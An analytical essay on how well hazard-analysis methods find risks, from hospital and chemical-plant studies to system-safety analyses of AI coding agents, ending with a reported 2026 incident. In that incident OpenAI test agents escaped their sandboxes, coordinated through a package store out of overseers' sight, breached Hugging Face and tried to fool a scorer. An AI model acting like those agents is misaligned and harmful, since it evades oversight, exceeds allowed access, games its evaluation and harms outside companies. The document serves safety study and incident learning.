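Most of the hospital and chemical plant teams that researchers have compared used structured methods, but most of those methods did not start from an assumed incident. The hospital teams, for example, worked forwards through each step of a process, using FMEA or a similar method. The studies are therefore better evidence about written procedures in general than about backward analysis. Two teams that work backwards from the same assumed incident might agree more because they share a starting point, but they would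 lose that advantage if each chose its own incident.

### Two hospital groups with one method

In 2009, two groups of staff from teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both groups divided the process into five similar steps, from starting the drug to stopping or continuing it. Each then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, so either group alone would have missed 33 failures that the other found.

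The groups also disagreed about which failures mattered most. In an FMEA, a team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a priority number. Suppose both groups score a failure 8 for probability and 8 for detection, but one scores its severity 3 and the other 4. Their priority numbers are 192 and 256, a difference of 64. If both groups instead score probability 3 and detection 8, and their severity scores are 8 and 9, the numbers are 192 and 216, a difference of only 24. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) objects to multiplying the scores at all, because they only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

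Shebl and colleagues also compared the groups' findings with the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of types the groups had identified. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither group had listed. In the remaining two, the prescription gave the wrong route of administration.

With only 22 incidents, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 77%, rather than exactly 59%. The incidents had also happened before the groups met, so some participants may have remembered them, which makes this an easier test than prediction. Hospital staff also report only a small fraction of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which reporting systems picked up about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found in patients' records. Omitted doses may be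 prominent in the database partly because a gap on a drug chart is easy to notice. Still, the groups could have learned about these omissions from their own trust's reports, and Shebl and colleagues suggest that FMEA teams check such reports in future.

### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how many hazards are on neither. Zoologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

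Suppose Team A lists 40 hazards, Team B lists 50, and 20 are on both lists. Team B has found half of Team A's hazards. If it is equally good at finding the hazards that Team A missed, its 50 are half of all the hazards there are, so the total is about 100. If the teams list n₁ and n₂ hazards, with m in common:

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

Between them, the teams found 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different hazards, so they missed about 30.

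The weak point is the assumption that Team B does equally well on what Team A missed. Some hazards are obvious to everybody and others to hardly anybody. Imagine a system with 40 obvious hazards and 160 obscure ones, where each team finds 90% of the obvious hazards and 10% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 36 + 16 = 52 entries. About 34 are on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives:

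52 × 52 / 34 ≈ 80

The teams have found 70 different hazards, so they would conclude that they had missed about 10. In fact they have missed 130.

Hazards that neither team could have thought of, perhaps because nobody told them about part of the system, are a worse problem. They have no effect on n₁, n₂ or m, so the estimate is the same however many there are.

The formula can also overestimate. A team of programmers and a team of lawyers would probably overlap less than chance predicts, because they would look for different hazards. Entries that aren't real hazards also raise the estimate, since two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. But reviewers of the same product often have similar training and read the same documents, so their estimate is more likely to be too low.

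### Two methods at a warfarin service

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, made such an estimate for a London service in which pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They set up two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service. One group used the Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT), in which facilitators go through the work step by step and ask questions such as "What if nobody obtained the patient list?" The other used HFMEA, a version of FMEA for healthcare. The SWIFT workshop took two hours and the HFMEA workshop took six, including lunch.

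The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the HFMEA group 72. Counting the overlap was difficult. Two of the researchers compared the lists independently, and their agreement was only moderate (0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They then added a category for partial matches, such as when one group listed staff being unaware that a patient needed transport and the other listed staff being unaware of any special requirement.

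If a partial match counts as half, the HFMEA group found 37% of the SWIFT group's risks, and the SWIFT group found 32% of the HFMEA group's. Potts and colleagues used a small-sample version of the formula to estimate a total of 190 risks. The table compares this with the simple formula's estimate for the two antibiotic groups.

| | Antibiotics: two FMEA groups | Warfarin: SWIFT and HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
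| Entries on each list | 50 and 50 | 61 and 72 |
| Entries in common | 17 | About 23 |
| Different hazards found | 83 | About 110 |
| Estimated total | About 147 | 190 |
| Estimated number missed by both | About 64 | About 80 |

The warfarin estimate depends heavily on how the researchers treated partial matches. Counting each one as a full match would lower the total to about 150, while ignoring them would raise it to nearly 260.

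The groups agreed least about the most serious risks. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match, including the risk that staff would record the wrong dose. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

Because these groups differed in their methods and their members, the study can't show which caused the disagreement. But the antibiotic groups used the same method and also shared only about a third of their entries. This suggests that changing the people may be enough to produce most of the disagreement, though the two studies may have used different standards for a match.

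Potts and colleagues also had incident investigations, staff interviews and oversight board minutes from earlier safety work on the service. These pointed to communication with family doctors and other health services as a major danger. Both workshops largely missed it because their diagram covered only work that the service itself controlled. The HFMEA group raised the general problem of whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" it because it didn't fit the procedure, and it never reached the final list. Neither group mentioned needle safety, although staff took blood, or possible mismatches between the electronic record and the patient's own paper record.

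The estimate of 190 doesn't account for any of these omissions, so the real total is probably higher. Reviewers of AI agents could easily make the same mistake. If two teams had analysed Anthropic's safeguards from a diagram that left out the contractor platforms, they might have agreed on every entry and both failed to notice that the filters were missing.

### Seven teams and an ammonia store

European law requires companies that handle large quantities of dangerous substances to give the authorities a risk analysis, so it matters to regulators whether different analysts reach similar results. In an exercise from 1988 to 1990, 11 teams carried out such an analysis, and their results differed greatly. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the organisers could not examine the causes of these differences in enough detail, so a second exercise began in 1998.

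This time, seven teams analysed a plant that stored ammonia, a toxic gas, in one refrigerated tank of 15,000 tonnes and ten smaller pressurised tanks. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and Britain's safety regulator. They received the same documents, visited the plant and shared the answers to their questions, but chose their own methods. Some worked upwards from small deviations, using methods such as HAZOP and SWIFT, and others used checklists based on past accidents. Still others used a Master Logic Diagram, which resembles a fault tree. These studies generally did not test backward analysis, and the use of the Master Logic Diagram was the main exception.

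The result was more encouraging than in the hospitals. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that the teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important events. However, these were events such as a tank rupturing or a pipe breaking, which an experienced analyst would hardly miss at an ammonia store. In a footnote, the researchers warn against applying the finding to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and the measures that would prevent them. An engineer trying to prevent a tank from bursting needs to know what could cause it, even if a fire service planning an evacuation may only need to know that it could happen.

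The teams disagreed far more about how often accidents would happen. For a rupture or disconnection of the arm that unloads trucks, one team's estimate works out to an accident about every 270 years and another's to one about every 6.7 million years. The estimates differed partly because the teams had considered different hazards. The team that estimated the highest frequency appears to have counted causes that others left out, such as the arm moving too far, and these made up most of its total.

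Despite these differences, the six teams that calculated frequencies broadly agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. The seventh team judged likelihood by counting how many independent things had to go wrong first. It put the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, while the other six put it among the least likely. It also judged the failure of the ship-unloading arm highly improbable because four barriers stood in the way, although four of the other teams ranked it as the most likely accident. Counting barriers doesn't measure how strong they are. A company that lists four safeguards around an AI agent has the same problem if the agent can easily get past each one.

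### Do experts without a procedure agree any better?

Given how much structured teams disagree, experts who simply study a system and give their judgement might do no worse. There appears to be no direct test of this, in which some teams use a procedure and others only their judgement to list the hazards of the same system. The closest is a third European exercise, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran for countries that had recently joined the EU or were preparing to join.

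*Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes how ten reviewers assessed an existing hazard analysis of a Hungarian plant that handled ethanol and the toxic gas sulphur dioxide. Some reviewers represented national regulators and others worked in research. Like METR with Anthropic's risk reports, they commented on somebody else's analysis instead of producing their own. They filled in a questionnaire, which gave the review some structure.

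All ten reviewers said that the authorities in their countries would accept the analysis, though two had reservations. They disagreed much more about its contents. The worst accident it described was a railway tank wagon bursting and releasing 54 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, for which the plant's operator had listed only one cause, a collision. Four reviewers considered this complete, so a regulator that consulted only one of the ten would have had a 40% chance of being told that nothing was missing. The other six thought there were more causes, and their suggestions included corrosion, overheating and a nearby fire.

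Fabbri and colleagues conclude that reviewers' opinions varied at least as much as in the earlier exercises, where teams had made their own analyses. This is an overall impression that includes disputes about probabilities and consequences, not a count of hazards, but it gives no reason to think that expert reviewers agree more than those teams did. The exercise also showed that a reviewer would often have to do a separate hazard identification to check whether a finished list was complete. The participants thought this was too much to ask of a regulator.

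Shebl and colleagues sent the finished FMEA to 56 other health workers and got comments from three, all senior doctors. One questioned the scoring scales, another said the groups had overlooked important failures, such as not checking for allergies, and the third had no objections. Three replies are too few to establish a rate of agreement, but they show that a hospital's impression of its own list could depend heavily on whom it asked.

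Experts from different professions can also disagree when they score the same list of failures. *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* reports that physicists and radiotherapists gave significantly different detection scores to 44% of the possible failures. The physicists generally gave higher scores, which in FMEA normally means that a failure is harder to catch. The paper suggests that the physicists knew more about what the department's checks covered, because they had designed many of them.

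### Why a written trail still helps

People who favour structured methods can accept most of this evidence. *Prevention is better* (Goodrum and Varkey, 2017) argues that healthcare relies too much on studying harm after it happens and should use FMEA more. An incomplete list of hazards may still prevent some accidents, as long as nobody assumes it is complete.

A better argument is that a structured analysis records its reasoning so that others can check it. The organisers of the ammonia exercise could compare the teams' assumptions line by line. For a leak from the pipeline that fed the plant, one team had counted 10 metres of pipe and another 1,000. The team that counted 10 metres still had the highest leak frequency, because it included damage from outside, which accounted for most of its result. Somebody who knew the plant could settle how much pipe to count and whether a vehicle could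 hit it. If two experts had only written "low" and "very low", there would have been no assumptions to compare. Experts can also record their reasoning, as METR did when it explained why it dismissed a danger, but a structured method requires them to. Lauridsen and colleagues recommend that analysts report their assumptions clearly, but admit that reporting all of them is difficult.

Written lists are also easy to combine. The antibiotic groups each listed 50 failures, and their combined list had 83. If each team independently finds half of the hazards, two teams will find 75% and three about 88%. But if all the teams use the same diagram, none of them will find a hazard that lies outside it. Giving the teams different material would probably be more useful. One could start from the design documents, another from incident reports and a third from users' complaints.

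Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used only one method. Potts and colleagues recommend using several, including some that look back at past incidents. They also suggest an easy way to handle concerns like the one the HFMEA group set aside, which is to record every issue that seems to fall outside the team's scope and regularly review whether the scope needs to change.

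## System-safety methods applied to a coding agent inside an AI company

In a 2026 paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Carlucci and colleagues used several methods on one AI agent, much as Potts and colleagues recommend for hospitals. The agent writes and runs code inside the company that developed it, where it may be able to change the company's infrastructure and even the tests the company uses to judge its models. The paper defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop such changes in time to prevent serious harm. This could happen without the agent having any aims of its own, if its changes piled up faster than the staff could undo them.

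The company in the paper is generic. Carlucci and colleagues based it on published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws, and assumed that it already had reasonable safeguards. For example, staff review the agent's code before adding it to the company's own, and employees can report worrying behaviour. They asked whether serious risks remained despite these safeguards.

Besides STPA, the study used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which is for plans, and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which is for everyday work. It modelled the company at a different level of detail for each method, so the numbers in the table are not scores for comparing the methods.

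| Method | What the analyst asks | Model of the company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| STECA | Is the published plan complete, with somebody responsible for each duty? | 15 controllers in a table of 21 rows | About 50 gaps and inconsistencies |
| STPA | How could each command become unsafe, and why? | 3 controllers with 7 control actions | 22 unsafe control actions |
| FRAM | Could ordinary variation lead to a loss even if everything works as designed? | 6 functions | 4 patterns of decline, and 2 more that the analysts discarded |

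### Duties with no named owner

A STECA analysis starts from a concept of operations, a document that describes who will control what and how they will know whether it is working. AI companies don't publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one, drawing mainly on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and on legislation. Where they couldn't tell from these sources which person or team was responsible for something, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. They then compared the plan's requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as supported, violated or unknown. Outsiders can't check the requirements marked unknown unless a company discloses the relevant information.

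The documents were fairly detailed about the safeguards and much less so about the people in charge of them. Four duties had no named owner:

- keeping the rules on what the agent may access up to date;
- assessing the catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter;
- pausing or restricting a model when staff lose confidence in it;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

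California's SB 53 requires the risk assessments and the incident reports, so an outsider might have expected to learn who produces them.

Four of the safeguards, including the access controls and the sandbox (a restricted environment in which the agent runs), had a similar gap. The documents describe what each safeguard enforces but not who writes its rules. Suppose one engineer gets an exception that lets the agent open another folder, and 30 colleagues do the same over the next year. Someone who approves each exception separately may never notice that the agent can now open nearly everything.

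Carlucci and colleagues also point to an imbalance in authority. An executive may let staff use a model before a full audit is complete, but they found nobody with a matching power to narrow a model's use. However, in their own table the same executive may "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, so the gap seems smaller than they suggest. Nobody is named as having the power to pull back a model that is already in use, which a company would need in an emergency. They also found no description of the information the executive would use to decide whether to authorise or restrict use.

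These findings are based on documents, and companies rarely publish who does what. Carlucci and colleagues accept that a duty may have an owner even where the documents don't name one. Describing a generic company could also hide gaps, because if one company names an owner for a duty and another doesn't, the combined description will probably include an owner. Still, a company could answer most of these findings in an afternoon by publishing the job title responsible for each duty. If its staff couldn't agree on a title, the company would have found a real hazard.

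### Stopping the agent too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses and eight hazards. The hazards include an agent with more permissions than its task requires, code that staff accept without an effective independent check, and a company too dependent on the agent to shut it down safely.

Each hazard has three constraints, covering prevention, correction and recovery. One hazard is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual abilities. To prevent this, the company must keep the safeguards matched to those abilities. If a mismatch develops, the company must detect it and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. If harm has already happened, the company must halt the model, examine what it did during the mismatch, repair the damage, and test the safeguards against the model's actual abilities before restarting it.

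The control structure has only three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. In one of the 22 unsafe control actions, the safety team stops the agent after it has produced something harmful. This can happen even if nothing breaks, because the team may see the need to act but have to follow a decision procedure that takes too long, or may receive the information late.

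Several of the paper's other explanations are also about organisations. A person who knows the safe action may be worse off for taking it, or may assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. Repeated false alarms can make people slow to react to a real problem. After a serious incident, people may stop the agent too readily, and colleagues who have lost work to a needless stop may be less willing to obey the next order to stop it. Training staff only to act faster would make some of these problems worse.

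The simple STPA diagram shows that the safety team can stop the agent, but the STECA analysis found no named owner for pausing or restricting a model. Stopping one running copy is a smaller decision than withdrawing a model, but an analyst who had read only the STPA diagram would probably assume that the company had assigned responsibility for both. The column for commands that last too long or end too soon is empty for all seven control actions, although a temporary permission that outlasts its task would fit there. Carlucci and colleagues cover a similar danger as a failure to change permissions, but the empty column suggests that analysts can work from a fixed set of questions without giving each one equal attention.

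### Decline without any failure

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, looks for hazards that can arise even when nothing fails and no command is unsafe. The analyst describes the work as a set of functions, such as "develop software using an AI agent" or "integrate changes into the codebase". Each function varies a little from day to day; for example, some instructions are vaguer than others, and some reviews are quicker. The analyst traces how the output of one function affects the next, then asks what would happen if several were at the edge of their normal, acceptable range at the same time. The "resonance" in the method's name refers to small variations that reinforce each other.

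Carlucci and colleagues describe a pattern in which safeguards weaken together over months. Exceptions accumulate, review requirements stay the same while the agent produces more code, and nobody updates the agent's standing instructions after an upgrade. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but all of them are made under the same pressures and each weakens the safeguards further.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a harmful change has to get past three independent checks, each of which misses one in ten. The share that gets through is:

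0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If each check is a little laxer and misses one in five, the share becomes:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

Eight times as many harmful changes now get through, although each check misses only twice as many as before. If a common cause, such as the quick-start option in the Replit example, also makes the three checks miss the same changes, the share that gets through could be as high as 0.2, or 200 times the original.

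Another pattern occurs suddenly, when the company replaces the model and the agent's behaviour changes, but the safeguards still suit the old model. This is most likely when staff get a new model before the company has finished testing it or adjusting the controls around it. It is probably also the easiest pattern to prevent, because a company knows when it will change models and can require somebody to reapprove the safeguards on that date.

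The remaining two patterns concern the evidence that people use to judge the agent's work. In the first, the agent's code becomes part of the codebase that it reads before its next task. Over time, more of the tests and documentation reflect the agent's judgement, including any systematic mistakes. In the second, reviewers receive the agent's explanation with its code. A convincing explanation can lead them to check whether the code does what the agent intended rather than whether it is safe. Carlucci and colleagues stress that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can make this mistake.

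The analysts discarded two other patterns. In the first, sensitive information would leave the company through side effects of the agent's work, which was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The second, decay of the control systems, turned out to be ordinary software maintenance. Listing rejected ideas makes it easier to judge how strict the analysts were, and few of the hazard analyses in hospitals or nuclear plants did this.

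A FRAM analyst assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, and that nothing is adapting to defeat the safeguards. This assumption may not hold for AI agents. None of the four patterns requires a scheming agent, but the company documents the paper draws on already record agents getting around restrictions, so an estimate based on ordinary variation alone could be too optimistic. Carlucci and colleagues also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, because an agent's output varies about as much as a person's and arrives much faster.

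### Were they right to reject fault trees?

Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees as too dependent on broken parts and clear triggering events, yet some of their own findings fit into one quite easily:

- **The company cannot undo a harmful change in time** (AND: both of the following)
  - The agent makes a harmful change.
  - Nobody stops or reverses it in time (OR: any of the following)
    - Staff don't know who has the authority to act.
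    - The person with authority has to wait for a slow decision procedure.
    - So many systems depend on the agent that stopping it would be unsafe.

None of these boxes contains a broken part, and the top event is a state that could develop over months. The objection about failures therefore applies mostly to what engineers usually write in the boxes. As with the Replit tree, though, the analyst might need another method, in this case STECA, to think of asking who has the authority to act.

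The case against fault trees is stronger for the FRAM patterns. The agent's code influences the tests, which influence whether staff accept its later code, and the cycle repeats. A fault tree cannot represent a loop, so the analyst would have to cut it at an arbitrary point. Fault trees also represent gradual decline poorly. The analyst could draw pressure to work faster as a common cause of several weak checks, but the tree would show the checks at one moment rather than their decline over time.

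Carlucci and colleagues lost a way to set priorities without statistics when they gave up fault trees. They don't rank their findings by severity or likelihood because public documents contain no figures on how often such events happen, and they think estimates would give a false impression of precision. That is a fair reason not to invent probabilities, but a reader with dozens of unranked scenarios doesn't know where to begin. The minimal cut sets from a fault tree would at least show which conditions can cause a failure by themselves and which do so only in combination with others.

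### What the paper can't confirm

FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, usually by observing them, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how work is supposed to happen. They had worried that public documents would contain too little detail for any of the methods. They found the documents better than expected, but did not confirm that any of the hazards exists at a real company. They also warned that other analysts would produce different lists, and the hospital studies are a reason to take that warning seriously.

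The three methods sometimes led to related findings. For example, the team used STECA to find that nobody was responsible for keeping the rules current, and FRAM to identify what might follow. These links make the findings more coherent but only weakly confirm them, because the same small team read the same documents for all three methods. Carlucci and colleagues suggest using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, but they ran the three in parallel for practical reasons, so nobody has tested that order.

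The paper claims that tests of the model alone would not have produced these findings. That is almost certainly true, since no test of a model can show who has the authority to withdraw it. But the paper doesn't compare its results with what experts find when they study the whole company without a fixed procedure, and METR's reviewers asked Anthropic about its organisation as well as its models. The paper is therefore stronger evidence for looking beyond the model than for using any of the three methods.

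A company could check some of the patterns fairly easily. Carlucci and colleagues propose tracking the number and age of exceptions to the agent's permissions, and the amount of agent-written code compared with what reviewers can handle. If exceptions rarely remain after the task that needed them, gradual weakening is probably not a serious problem at that company. They suggest that companies publish summary figures and give the details to an auditor in confidence, because some of the details could help an attacker. Current AI laws mostly require companies to publish their frameworks, not this kind of operational data.

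### Earlier analyses and a set of prompts

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to several smaller AI projects, using information collected from the people involved. For one project, the lead author met a machine-learning developer and data scientist, worked mainly from a published paper about the project, and checked the resulting hazards with subject experts and against other research. The steps were standard, but deciding what counted as a loss or a controller took judgement, and the analyses differed on this. Mylius then applied STPA to a published scenario about an agent inside an AI company and identified technical, human and organisational causes that a less structured analysis might miss.

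Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, provide a table of prompts to help human analysts with one part of the work, explaining how a command could become unsafe. The prompts are based on STAMP, the theory behind STPA. One describes an AI system whose goals differ from those its designers intended, and which obeys a command only when doing so doesn't interfere with its own goals. An analyst examining a shutdown command would consider whether this could happen in their own case. The table can also be read in reverse, from a characteristic of AI to its possible effects, which may be more useful to people who write rules. The paper covers only a simple arrangement in which people control a system containing AI while it is in operation. It leaves out interactions between several agents, malicious people, and the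 layers of management and regulation above the controller, where the STECA analysis found the most gaps. Barrett and colleagues don't claim that the table is complete or better than the alternatives, and they didn't compare analysts with and without the prompts.

### The cost of a thorough list

STPA has a reputation for being slow, partly because each step multiplies the number of items. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, give the example of a small system with 20 control actions. If each can become unsafe in four ways, and each of those has four kinds of explanation, the analyst has to consider:

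20 × 4 × 4 = 320 loss scenarios

The number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of control actions, although this growth has been described as exponential. Forty control actions would give 640 scenarios. The analysis of the coding agent still produced about 250 scenarios from only seven control actions. At ten minutes each, an engineer would need about 42 hours to read and judge them.

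Figures from real projects are scarce. According to Mylius, two engineers at Google spent five months part-time on a pilot of STPA, and Google thought that finding the same defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. An AI company that releases a new model every few months could not repeat a five-month project for each release. It might not have to, because much of the control structure stays the same when the model changes, and the analyst could concentrate on the parts that change.

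A language model can write scenarios much faster than a person. Carlucci and colleagues had one write 250 scenarios, which they then verified. They used a separate instance to group the scenarios into approximately 30 more general types by their count, though their list has 35. They warn that the model may have influenced which scenarios they considered, so the list is best treated as a set of candidates.

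### How good are the models' lists?

Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an aircraft braking system from the STPA handbook. They gave the model a diagram of the system, lists of losses and hazards, and a few examples, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then judged the results.

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
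|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The score for loss scenarios is less impressive than it looks. The list of hazards included some from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these. One described a communication error that prevents a satellite from collecting scientific data. The judges accepted all 22 as correct and useful, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a scenario may be linked directly to a hazard. But a scenario about satellite data doesn't help someone make aircraft brakes safe. If those 22 are not counted as useful, the score is 27 out of 50, or 54%. Earlier studies with older models had found that about half of the output or less was correct.

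The researchers acknowledge that the test was small and that the model may have seen the handbook during training. They measured how many of the model's entries were good, but not how many hazards it missed. Newer models may well make fewer errors than GPT-4o, but an error-free list could still omit an important hazard. The model did find one omission in the handbook, where a radiation therapy example did not link a bystander's exposure to the loss that covers injuries to bystanders.

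In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent omissions by having ordinary software control part of the analysis. The language model first describes the losses, hazards and control structure. The software then creates four blank entries for every control action, one for each way the action could become unsafe. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply.

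They ran the tool with five models on an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a landing controller for drones. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. The range is probably this wide because the models also generate the list of control actions. If a model leaves an action out of the control structure, the software creates no blank entries for it. The warfarin teams had the same problem when their diagram ended at the edge of their own service. The numbers don't show which list was best, because nobody counted how many of the 183 entries were sound or how many hazards were missing from the 45.

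### Who checks the tool?

A tool that drafts a safety analysis can itself cause harm, for instance by citing a standard that doesn't exist. Tetteh and colleagues therefore applied STPA to this kind of tool. They identified hazards, such as the tool keeping no record of its requests to the model or a report going out with unresolved errors, and derived eight rules for running such a tool safely. Their own tool now logs every request and won't produce a report for distribution until automatic checks pass, unless an engineer overrides them and gives a written reason.

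They then tested whether the tool would arrive at the same eight rules by analysing a description of itself. It covered all eight with two strong models, but only three with two weaker ones. It also covered all eight when it analysed a different tool, a code-review assistant. The researchers counted a rule as covered if certain keywords appeared in the analysis, which is a generous test. When another language model judged some of the analyses, it agreed only moderately with the keyword count (0.39 out of 1).

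One of Tetteh and colleagues' results did not hold when they repeated the experiment. An early run suggested that the tool covered more of the eight rules when they gave it a fuller set of written principles. With fixed settings, it covered six rules with no principles and three with the full set. Further runs suggested that most such differences were noise. Tetteh and colleagues reported this openly, but another company might easily have run the experiment once and published the first result.

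A different experiment, which gave clearer results, used 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations or excessive confidence. Principles written specifically for hazard analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. A company that uses a language model for this work should therefore probably spend its time on instructions specific to hazard analysis. However, the same researchers wrote the principles and the scoring rules, and no practising safety engineers scored the answers independently.

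Together, these experiments cost only tens of dollars in model fees. At that price, a company could have several models analyse every release and compare their lists, as the hospital researchers compared their teams. It would have the same difficulty deciding what counts as a match. For most kinds of entry, Tetteh and colleagues found match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower when they compared lists by shared words than when they compared them by meaning. Close agreement would also be weak evidence if the models had learned from much of the same text, as it is for teams with the same training.

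Judging the output is now the part that takes the most effort. An engineer who receives 183 neatly written entries may overlook a missing control action, as the students overlooked the missing branches of the pruned fault tree. Engineers could reduce this risk by drawing the control structure themselves before they see the model's version. That would take longer than approving a finished list, but it would give them something to compare the model's version with.

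## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: could a review have found it?

Carlucci and colleagues published their hazard analysis of a coding agent in June 2026, but could not confirm that any of the hazards they listed existed at a real company. The following month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The breach is a rare chance to compare earlier lists of hazards with a serious incident.

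Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. It is by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. To pass, an agent must use the specified weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep each agent in its own sandbox, cut off from the internet and the other agents, but the agents could install software from a package store that OpenAI ran internally.

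OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. On 8 July, some of them began leaving messages for each other in the package store. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined in and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some assigned work to the rest. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents ran their own code inside the company's live systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

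Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after a separate security alert.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They had quickly worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the target programs, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, because they had what STPA terms a wrong process model, they spent days looking for ways to fool a check that did not exist.

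OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check this classification carefully. The agents' motives matter for prevention because keeping the answers off the internet would do little to stop agents that are trying to learn how the scorer works.

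### Two months of warnings

The behaviour had begun much earlier, during training. OpenAI's report describes a series of signs:

- On 8 May, an agent could not reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, so it tried to get to the internet through the package store. OpenAI had made the task impossible by accident.
- On 12 May, another agent left a note in the store asking whether anyone had a missing file.
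- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- Late on 4 July, the agents' activity put the store out of action. Responders found the next day that someone had taken administrator control of it, and they took it offline.

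Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI did respond to the last sign by rebuilding the store, withdrawing a password that many agents had shared, blocking the routes the agents had used and telling the store's developer about the flaw. But it restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight, about three hours after the start of the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined.

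In fault-tree terms, OpenAI had blocked some branches under an OR gate and left others open. The repairs also did not address why the agents were looking for a way out. Many tasks were still impossible, and thousands of very persistent agents still shared one service. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise the significance of the message board. They seem to have treated the episode as a software flaw, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company later concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to do what people intend) as of security.

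Some of OpenAI's staff had already encountered a central hazard two weeks before the breach. They could have learned from a review what it might lead to.

### The enabling conditions

The reports describe at least seven enabling conditions. The evidence is best for the impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than one that some model had solved:

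(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

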